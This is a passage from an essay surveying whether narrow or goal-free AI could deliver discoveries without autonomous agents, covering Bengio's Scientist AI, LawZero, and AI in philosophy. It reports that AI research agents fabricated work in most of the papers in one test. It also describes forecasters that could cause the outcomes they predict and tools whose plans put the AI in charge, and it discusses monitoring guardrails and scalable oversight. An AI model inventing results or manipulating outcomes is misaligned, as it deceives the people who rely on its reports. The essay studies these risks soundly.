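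The comparison with long-lived species is fairly weak. Horseshoe crabs include many past and present species, while humans are a single species. A fairer comparison would be between horseshoe crabs and mammals, which have lasted over 200 million years, or between humans and one species of horseshoe crab. A typical mammal species survives for roughly a million years, so 300,000 years is not a poor record for a species that is still alive. Klotz acknowledges that he is comparing humans with survivors, when countless unintelligent lineages have died out. Humans are also the only generally intelligent species we can study, and they haven't gone extinct.

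Species without intelligence may also endanger themselves. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time, and some geologists think this brought on an ice age severe enough to threaten the cyanobacteria too. Another reason the evidence from mass extinctions is weak is that no animal alive when the asteroid hit 66 million years ago could have seen it coming, while in 2022 NASA deliberately changed the orbit of a small asteroid. Klotz thinks the best objection to his view is that intelligence might prevent extinction, but he replies that intelligent species seem to create extinction risks faster than they learn to manage them.

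That reply does not depend on the crabs. It is close to Bostrom's worry about the urn, and the past century of nuclear physics gives it some support. But it also separates Klotz's argument from the others against racing. Better alignment, friendlier rivals and a slower schedule would all reduce the risks that Russell, Armstrong and Katzke describe, and somebody who wants AGI eventually could ask for all three. If Klotz is right, even a careful international project would be building the wrong thing. He limits his claim to general intelligence and excludes specialized abilities such as a bat's echolocation, so it gives no reason to avoid a machine that can only predict the shapes of proteins.

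## Getting the discoveries from narrower AI

Most of the arguments against racing concern AI systems that pursue goals. A program that only predicts protein shapes has no goal that would lead it to resist a shutdown. Several people have therefore argued that humanity can get most of the knowledge AGI might provide without building autonomous general agents. Some would rely on large collections of specialised tools, and others on a single system with broad knowledge but no goals.

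### Tools instead of colleagues

Dennett argued in a 2019 essay that people should build intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues. He accepted that conscious machines are possible in principle but saw no need for them, since the world already has plenty of conscious beings. We can trust a colleague's promises partly because colleagues have something to lose. An AI system that its owners could restore from a backup would have little to fear from punishment, so we would have little reason to trust its promises. Dennett also worried that people would credit tools with understanding they lacked. He wanted developers to disclose the known gaps in their systems, as drug companies list side effects, and to leave out humanlike touches that hide those gaps.

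The point about promises matters less in science than in medicine or war, because researchers can test a hypothesis no matter who proposed it. It matters more when a result is too long or too expensive to check.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a possible world of AI tools in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictures advanced AI as a growing set of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. To develop a drug, people might use one service to survey the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to predict side effects. If they needed a skill that no service had, a service for developing AI would train a new one. Together, the services could do anything an AGI could, although no single system would have a long-term aim. Drexler doesn't think this makes agents harmless. *Unfortunately,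 I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he calls the importance of concerns about agents "assumed, not debated".

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow more than Drexler's bounded services. Aguirre (2023) argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and he expanded the argument in 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*. He objects to the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would accept systems with one or two of them. A driverless car is autonomous and fairly intelligent, but it can only drive. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, was intelligent and general but did little on its own. According to the essay's website, systems with all three "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure", so the ban isn't necessarily permanent.

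Of the three properties, autonomy is the easiest to add. Making a model more intelligent or more general takes a great deal of computing power, but a programmer can make a chatbot more autonomous by writing software that feeds its answers back to it and carries out its instructions. People did this with GPT-4 within weeks of its release. A system that is already general and highly intelligent may therefore be close to the combination Aguirre wants to avoid, whereas a protein predictor is far from it.

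### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants AI that is intelligent and general but has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be highly intelligent but have almost no way to act. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

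A language model learns to continue human writing, so it can pick up the writers' aims along with their facts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would start by rewriting most training sources as records of who claimed what. If a company writes that its drug cures migraines, the dataset records that the company wrote this, which is true even if the drug doesn't work, and treats whether it works as a separate unknown. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as facts.

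Next, the system proposes explanations for these records and works out how probable each one is. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that the drug works. The company would make its claim 90% of the time if the drug worked and 30% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, which tells one how to revise a probability in light of evidence, the claim raises the probability to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

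An independent trial then finds a benefit, which would happen 80% of the time if the drug worked and 10% if it didn't. That raises the probability that the drug works to about 86%. A model that imitated the company's writing would just reproduce the claim that the drug works.

To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of the possible explanations, giving more weight to the more likely ones. If a drug has an 86% chance of working, and a patient has a 60% chance of improving if it works and a 30% chance if it doesn't, the patient's overall chance of improving is 0.86 × 60% + 0.14 × 30%, or about 56%. Real questions have far too many possible explanations to calculate this exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result.

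Finally, a separate program uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of a harm the developers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the program withholds the answer.

### Why it might stay free of goals

Bengio's main safeguard is a training rule that he and his colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers may train the system to predict what its answers would cause, but must never reward it for causing one outcome over another. For example, a forecaster rewarded whenever its public predictions come true could learn to announce that a bank will fail, because the announcement would start a run on the bank. A forecaster trained only on a fixed set of past records would gain nothing from doing this.

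The 2026 paper also gives a bound on the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor anyway:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

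The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, which would be a poor assumption because a single false belief, such as that conversations of this kind are always harmless, could produce all 10,000. If one predictor in a hundred held that belief, the dangerous share would be at least 1%. The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions of *C* and *R*, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but that experiments alone could not confirm it. Their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

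### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main result so far is the safety argument above. The 2026 paper sets requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished algorithm, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes the experiments that would test the assumptions.

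LawZero's researchers have also experimented on existing language models. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This might mean that a model can detect when developers are training it, which would be useful to know about present systems, but the experiment doesn't test Scientist AI.

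*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not settled on a product. The chip company Nvidia donated computing power that month so that LawZero could train and evaluate the core components. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers that year, so Scientist AI may arrive after the systems it is meant to make unnecessary.

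The first product will be a guardrail that checks what other companies' agents propose to do. In an example from *AI Safety (2026)*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before the agent can go ahead. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He hoped to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the largest scale. The guardrail may be useful, but making agents safer is a different project from getting discoveries without them, and LawZero has yet to show that Scientist AI can discover anything.

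### AGI as a research goal

AGI could be a bad target for researchers even if it posed no risk of catastrophe. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* argues that the goal makes six existing problems in the field worse. One is an illusion of consensus, since researchers who agree to pursue AGI may have different machines in mind. Another is "generality debt", in which developers who promise a system that can do everything can put off deciding what it should do and how to test it. A third is the "goal lottery", in which a goal attracts money and talent because it is exciting or profitable, regardless of its scientific merit.

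Borhane Blili-Hamelin, lead author of the 2025 paper, and two colleagues argued in 2024 that definitions of AGI contain value judgments about which abilities matter, and that a wider range of people should help make those judgments. The 2025 paper concludes that researchers should pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. For researchers who want a unifying goal, it suggests supporting and benefiting human beings, but that goal is at least as vague as AGI.

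The objection to vagueness is convincing, because a project can't fail if nobody has defined success. It is less clear whether work on AGI crowds out better science. DeepMind's founders set out to build general intelligence, and AlphaFold was funded partly because of that ambition. But the AlphaFold team succeeded by working on one precise problem, with a regular international competition to measure progress.

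### Why people might prefer agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain why a very capable AI needn't be an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would work out the same route and then drive it. If planning and acting are separate steps, developers can build an AI that only plans.

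The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that leaving out agency makes AI both slower and less intelligent. The loss of speed is another case of Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project has ten equally long steps, and AI does nine of them ten times faster while a person still decides what to try next. The project then runs about 5.3 times as fast, compared with ten times for an agent that does everything. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster than people, the project with a person in it runs only 9.2 times as fast, while the agent reaches 100. So as the tools improve, a project that keeps a person involved falls further behind one run by an agent. The person may also make the results worse. Gwern notes that by about 2007, players of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, were increasingly losing because of the humans' mistakes.

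This argument applies much less to laboratory science. In the earlier example, the trials take seven years, so people who spent six months making the decisions would finish only about 7% later than an agent that decided instantly. A drug company might well accept that delay in return for safety, but a trading firm would not. Much of the pressure to build agents therefore comes from outside science. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that AI companies want agents because their customers do. Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still betting on agents for quick returns, according to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). As a result, the best AI that scientists can buy may be an agent, even if they would have been content with a tool.

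Gwern argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. For example, doctors who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Gwern adds that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. That is true of capability, but the agent might be much less safe, and the argument doesn't show that its advantage would be large. Language models learn mostly by predicting text that already exists. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that developers use most of the training data at this stage, before they train the models by trial and error.

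### Choosing experiments without an agent

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that a system without goals can also help researchers choose experiments, because probabilities are enough to compare them. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict the same result, the experiment would not help decide between them. If one theory gives a 90% chance of a positive result and the other 10%, the experiment would supply about 0.53 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle the question. A researcher could ask the system for the most informative experiment the laboratory can afford, then decide whether to run it.

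This works well for one experiment at a time. But a long investigation also requires remembering the overall aim, noticing when a line of work is failing and changing the plan. If people do that, they become the slow step in Gwern's calculation. If software does it by repeatedly querying the predictor for what to try and then running the experiment, the whole system is an agent, even though the predictor is not. LawZero's answer is to have the predictor check each action for danger and to keep the planning in separate code that people can inspect, which would at least let them read the goal.

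Other researchers are building agents for the whole research process. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems that propose a hypothesis, run the experiment in an automated laboratory and start again with the results. ARIA says these systems are at an early stage. Recent tests suggest that agents are still poor at open-ended research. In one, described in Mint Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

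Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested nine AI systems on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, most often because they described work the system had not done. One of the nine systems also served as the judge, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact figures are doubtful. Still, a system that invents results to make its work look finished is the kind of system Bengio wants to avoid. Neither test included a tool without goals, so neither shows that such a tool would have done better.

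### Harmful answers

A tool can cause harm without having any goals. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary of a plan may leave out its worst side effect, or present it in the most attractive light. People also check a tool less carefully the more they trust it. *Tools want to become agents* describes a stranger risk. Someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources, and the most capable resource is the tool itself. The best plan may then be to put the AI in charge, and a user who follows that plan has created an agent.

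Users can also do this on purpose. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that someone could keep asking Scientist AI what an agent would do next, carry out each answer and report what happened. Someone could also ask it how to make a biological weapon. A guardrail could block both kinds of request, but only if whoever controls the system leaves it on. Bostrom's worry about dangerous inventions applies to tools too, because a recipe for a weapon works equally well whether or not the system that produced it had goals.

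Tools may also make later agents more powerful. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that an agent could use any planning and forecasting tools that already existed. It considers speeding up work on agents so that they arrive before the tools become too good. That would make sense only if agents were coming soon no matter what anyone did, which Aguirre denies.

### AlphaFold and the mathematical models

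AlphaFold is the best evidence that narrow AI can produce scientific discoveries. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids and gives each part of the prediction a reliability score. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold can't explain why a disease occurs or decide which protein is worth studying, but biologists can do that themselves.

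It succeeded partly because every question had the same form, so its developers could state the whole problem in advance. Other problems probably share this feature, such as predicting the properties of new materials. Where laboratories can also supply solved examples, as they did for proteins, there is little reason to wait for AGI.

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024 DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary English. The discoveries of 2026 also came from general models. A proof can require ideas from any part of mathematics, and nobody knows beforehand which ones, so it is hard to decide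 what a narrow system should leave out.

But the same results show much less need for autonomy. Nearly every one of OpenAI's October manuscripts took a single prompt, which is close to how people use a tool. A general system that only answered questions might therefore have found many of the year's results, although the Navier–Stokes proof, which used thousands of cooperating agents, is better evidence for autonomy. Bengio wants to build roughly that kind of question-answering system. However, leading models learn to reason through the trial-and-error training that he blames for unwanted goals, and nobody has yet shown that a system trained his way could prove anything comparable.

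## Whether AI can make progress in philosophy

When OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mathematicians already agreed on what would count as a solution. Nobody could run the same exercise in philosophy. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out that professional philosophers have no shared list of important open questions. Even with one, they would have no agreed way to judge the answers.

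*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls questions of this kind "conceptual". Nobody can look up or measure the answer to such a question, and no widely accepted method settles it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, while whether a chemical causes cancer is not. Many questions are partly conceptual. Mathematicians can prove that no voting system satisfies a certain list of rules, but not that those rules capture what people mean by a fair election.

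Without a way to check answers, it is hard to train an AI system in philosophy or to tell whether the training worked. Developers can train a model in mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer marks as correct, but in philosophy they would have to reward whatever a judge approved of, and the model might just learn to please the judge. Even if a model produced the true theory of free will, philosophers would have to pick it out from dozens of false ones that clever people also find convincing.

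### Reasons for optimism

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate doesn't cover the rest of philosophy, and it isn't a forecast of whether or when anyone will build such systems. The blogger also claims, without giving a number, that AI systems that missed the right answers would probably still get closer to them than people do.

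The main reason for optimism is that people already seem to know things they can't check. Nobody could observe the difference between a universe that is billions of years old and one that appeared five minutes ago with every sign of age, yet we know ours is billions of years old. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers also know some less obvious things, such as that average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average happiness, is not the right moral theory. Evolution selected for reproduction, which favoured general intelligence, and some philosophical ability emerged as a by-product. A superintelligence might also gain philosophical ability by default, and developers could aim for it directly.

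Philosophy also needs almost no experiments, so by the bottleneck calculation used earlier for science, it could progress very fast once AI was good at it. And a world with advanced AI would have an enormous amount of labour for inventing better training methods. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that inventing the right method might itself require the ability to answer questions that nobody can check.

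The argument from human knowledge is strongest where nobody disagrees. But Bentham's Bulldog claims to know, among other things, the solution to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a probability puzzle that still divides the people who study it. Those on the other side presumably feel just as sure. If feeling sure isn't knowledge, machines that acquired philosophical ability the way people did might also end up confident but divided. A further problem is that moral intuitions may have spread because they helped our ancestors cooperate, which they could have done even if they were false.

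The philosopher Daniel Kaufman doubts that even apparent refutations last. In a post on Leiter Reports (2026), he complains that functionalism about the mind was dead until excitement about AI revived it. He also thinks that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presume human feelings. Bentham's Bulldog responds to that kind of worry by arguing that models learn human intuitions from human writing, and that current models already give the answer that pointless intense pain is bad. If moral insight still requires consciousness, Bentham's Bulldog argues, people should build conscious AI systems to do the moral philosophy. But Metzinger called for a moratorium because such systems might suffer.

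### Philosophers grade the machines, then machines grade machines

One of the training methods in the post relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. Most philosophers could not have written Derek Parfit's books on ethics and personal identity, but many can tell that they are very good. Bentham's Bulldog proposes building on this in stages:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
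2. Developers modify the systems to score higher, until the best ones are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which can therefore improve beyond the level that humans could have judged.
4. Each new generation grades the one after it.

AI safety researchers hope to use a similar approach, called scalable oversight, to supervise systems too capable for people to check directly.

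The rule against grading conclusions stops philosophers from training a machine to repeat their own opinions, but it also removes a safeguard against bad premises. Someone who assumes that only their own nation's interests matter can build a consistent ethics on that premise, and a grader who looked only at the reasoning might give it full marks. Each round of training could then make the system more coherent without bringing it closer to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog would let graders treat a sufficiently absurd conclusion as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong. They could then mark down the nationalist's argument, but graders in a slaveholding society might have used the same rule to mark down an argument for abolition.

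Graders can also mistake persuasiveness for quality. If a fluent bad argument gets a higher mark than a clumsy good one, training will produce more fluent bad arguments, and the next generation of graders will learn from them. Such errors can compound. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that those standards survived ten generations would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. People would find it hard to notice the failure, because by then they would be unable to judge the machines' arguments.

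As a check, developers could run several ladders with different systems and trust the answers on which the ladders converged. This would work better if the systems were independent, but most models learn from much the same writing. PulseAugur's *AI models show artificial consensus, collapsing philosophical heterogeneity* summarises a paper by Yuanming Shi and Andreas Haupt, who used language models as stand-ins for panels of philosophers and found that the models agreed far too much to represent the profession. Agreement among such models may therefore be weak evidence that an ethical answer is right, since it may come mostly from their similar training.

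### Ranking ways of reasoning on questions with answers

Bentham's Bulldog considers a different proposal, from Carl Shulman, arguably the most promising. Shulman also co-authored the mathematical model of AI races described earlier. Under his proposal, developers would train several superintelligent systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might put great weight on simplicity, another on fitting every observation, and a third on intuitions about particular cases. Developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask those that did best the philosophical questions.

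The idea is that good habits of thought are useful everywhere. Someone who notices weak evidence, considers alternatives and admits mistakes will probably be both a better forecaster and a better philosopher. The contest would also need no philosophical judges, so a system couldn't win by flattering them.

However, a contest like this can only distinguish systems by the answers it checks. Suppose two systems reason identically about everything in science, but one has the intuition that animal suffering matters and the other that it doesn't. They would get the same score no matter how many physics questions were added, yet they would give opposite advice about factory farming. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not reach the right moral view without the right intuitions, but hopes that a superintelligence would at least lack familiar human biases, such as our inability to feel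 the difference between a thousand deaths and a million.

A winning rule could also be the wrong one for philosophy. Physicists have done very well by preferring simple theories, so a constitution that favoured simplicity might win the contest and then lead a system to prefer a moral theory with one principle over one with seven. Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity is a guide to truth in ethics, and choosing a constitution by its ranking would settle the question without anyone arguing for the answer. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several top systems, which would reduce the influence of any one constitution but wouldn't remove a bias they all shared.

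Philosophy could supply a few checkable questions of its own. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers accepted them. Developers could train a system only on earlier writing and see whether it found the counterexamples. This philosophical version of Hassabis's 1911 test would measure whether a system could anticipate arguments that philosophers later accepted. It would not directly measure truth, but it would be harder to pass by sounding clever.

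### How well models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues reasoned that philosophers who will never agree about utilitarianism can still often agree about whether a particular objection to it is any good. So they collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on topics that included ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. They rated each critique by hand for how central the disputed point was, how strongly the critique attacked it, and whether the critique was correct and clear.

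One of the texts contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which David Hume famously doubted was possible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only reports her belief, and someone who rejected morality altogether could accept it. Three human raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it devastating. A better critique targets the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters scored it between 0.95 and 1.

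Each model ranked critiques of the same text and was scored on how often it got the order wrong, with bigger penalties for bigger mistakes. Random guessing scored 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.080. Within each company, the newer and larger models generally did better, so whatever makes models more capable in general also seems to improve their judgement of arguments.

Extra reasoning time made little difference, though. Many models can reason at length before answering, which Cooper and colleagues call "thinking". The figures below are error scores, so lower is better.

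| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |

All of these differences are within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, that counts against Shulman's proposal, which depends on good reasoning carrying over in this way. But the overall ranking suggests that some reasoning ability does carry over.

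The models are from 2025, and later ones may have closed the gap. The scores may also overstate the models' ability. AI wrote a disproportionate share of the bad critiques in the collection, and the long human ones were almost always good, so a model could score well by recognising the style. The ranking treated as correct came from one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique. The test therefore measures agreement with a careful expert, which is probably the most anyone can offer in philosophy at the moment.

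Tests of moral reasoning have given mixed results. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes MoReBench, a benchmark that scored models against checklists written by people and found the models' moral reasoning limited. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which judges rated models' moral reasoning, under favourable conditions, at human level or better. A checklist can show whether a model noticed the relevant considerations, but disagreements among moral philosophers are mostly about how much each consideration should count.

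### What philosophers make of AI's work

Language models can pass for philosophers fairly easily. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes research in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, imitated Dennett. Experts could tell its text from his more often than chance, but less often than expected. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether a human or a language model had written a justification for a choice, and their accuracy stayed below 75%. Neither result is much evidence that the models' philosophy is good, since a parody of a philosopher can also be hard to tell from the real thing.

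Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The scholars assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions, rated AI's abilities and gave interviews. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports that the scholars first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally objected on principle that it lacked understanding, a body and responsibility for what it wrote. But in the blind assessments they credited the AI's answers with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers.

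Meng and his colleagues conclude that the scholars failed to update their beliefs as AI improved. Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, mentions a less charitable reading, that they changed their standard once AI met it, and a kinder one, that AI led them to think harder about what philosophy is. The scholars may have been consistent, since someone can find an answer original and still think that doing philosophy means standing behind what one says. Sixteen people are also too few to represent the profession, and original answers in philosophy are often wrong.

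Better numbers on how many philosophers use AI come from *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl 2026). The philosopher Max Noichl ran a detection program on 11,954 papers published from 2021 to 2026. He set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of the text from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which people wrote before ChatGPT came out. By 2026 it flagged about 12%. Roughly one percentage point of that is probably false alarms, and *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous 2026) notes that the figure would change with a different program or threshold.

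The 12% figure measures AI use, not the quality of the philosophy. Noichl counted any text that had been through an AI model, so a paper that a philosopher wrote in Portuguese and had a model translate would count the same as one written entirely by a model. The program would also miss a paper whose author got the central idea from a model but wrote the text without one, although that would be much better evidence that AI can do philosophy. Publication doesn't prove that experts approved of the AI's contribution either, because AI also writes some referees' reports, according to Weinberg (2026) in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*.

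### A contest and a prototype

The first AI Philosophy Competition should provide more direct evidence of how good AI-written philosophy is. Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026. AI had to write most of each essay, though some human guidance was allowed, and entrants had to explain in a separate report how they produced it. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr. First prize is $3,000, and another $5,000 will go to creative methods. The organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

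A brilliant winning essay would show that AI can produce good philosophy at least occasionally, with a person choosing what to submit. Readers couldn't tell from the essay how many bad ones the entrant threw away, so the reports on methods may be more informative than the essays. The judges also won't be comparing the entries with human essays on the same topics. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the panel good but notes that it leans toward fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. An excellent essay in one of those areas, such as the logic of conditionals, would leave open whether AI can say anything worthwhile about a subject like grief.

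Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are more ambitious. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes their prototype, Pensatura, which is meant to provide "philosophy on demand" for people who have decisions to make. In Clay's example, an AI company has to decide how far to trust a research system to act by itself when the system helped write the tests it passed. Pensatura divides such a question among many AI tasks, which look up sources, develop arguments and raise objections. It stores each argument with its premises, its conclusion and a statement of how the premises support the conclusion. Later tasks can attack or build on any of these parts, so the work accumulates.

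Pensatura also translates some arguments into Lean, which can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. The argument about Aunt Dahlia is valid, so Lean would accept it, even though Lean cannot check whether all her beliefs are true. The translation is still useful, because philosophers do make logical mistakes, and a checked argument shows exactly which premises an opponent has to deny.

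The prototype already processes around 2 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word), and Clay expects this to grow to hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. He calls the results more impressive than he had ever imagined, but he is also looking for funding. He is asking philosophers to help work out how to tell whether the system has succeeded, so Pensatura is producing a great deal of philosophy before anyone has settled how to judge it. In his introduction to the post, Weinberg doubts the assumption that philosophy is mainly about producing answers.

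### Philosophy as a problem of scale

David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks that large amounts of computing could produce philosophical progress even without smarter models. In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), he admits that AI's philosophical prose is often atrocious, that models tend to dwell on minor technical points, and that there is no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. But he argues that AI suits philosophy because philosophical questions depend on one another across the whole subject. A metaphysician may need results from the philosophy of language, the theory of knowledge and physics, and no one can follow all of them. He thinks thousands of AI agents could gather the relevant claims, formalize published theories and search for counterexamples.

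Causation is a good subject for this method. Philosophers often test theories of causation on neuron diagrams, in which each circle stands for a cell that either fires or doesn't, and arrows show which cells make others fire or stop them from firing. Suppose cell A fires, which makes C fire, which makes E fire. Cell B also fires, and would have made E fire through D if A hadn't blocked D. According to a simple theory, A caused E to fire only if E wouldn't have fired without A. But E would have fired anyway, because of B, so the theory implies that A was not a cause, although nearly everyone thinks it was.

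The philosopher David Lewis repaired the theory by counting A as a cause of E if a chain of such dependences connects them. C wouldn't have fired without A, and once A had blocked D, E wouldn't have fired without C, so the repaired theory gives the right answer. But it gives the wrong answer when a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. She wouldn't have ducked without the boulder, and she wouldn't have survived without ducking, so the theory implies that the boulder caused her survival.

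A computer could draw every possible diagram with up to, say, six cells and work out what each theory implies about each of them. In an afternoon, it would find the counterexamples that took philosophers decades to find. If it then found a simple theory that matched people's judgements in all the diagrams, this would be progress by most standards, because philosophers of causation have been looking for such a theory. It might not end the debate, because each theory is tested against what people say about the diagrams. A philosopher could reply that people are sometimes wrong about causes, or that "cause" has several meanings that no single theory should try to capture.

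In *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, Laas discusses on Estonian radio a recent book by Louis Vervoort, who wants AI to start with small philosophical problems and leave the meaning of life for later. The first step is to map the existing solutions, which Vervoort thinks language models already do very well. The next is to find a theory that fits as many related problems as possible. For example, an account of causation should agree with science, everyday usage, and the intuition that people are responsible for what they freely do. Vervoort predicts that AI will do more and more of this step too.

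Strohmaier expects the method to work best in areas that are already partly formal, such as decision theory. In other areas, he hopes AI will at least show which positions hold up after thousands of objections and replies. That would help, but formalizing a theory requires deciding whether the formal version is faithful to the original, which Cooper and colleagues give as an example of a conceptual question. A Kantian whose theory failed the computer's tests could always say that the computer had tested a different theory. In an earlier essay, AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, however, Noichl argued that the AI systems then foreseeable would help people find their way around philosophy but would not produce interesting philosophy on their own.

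### White shoes and black ravens

The economist John Quiggin has described what it is like to work on a philosophical problem with AI. *Ravens and robots* (John Q, 2026) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Seeing a black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", which a white shoe seems to support. So a white shoe should be evidence that all ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written about the puzzle accept this and add that the evidence is extremely weak.

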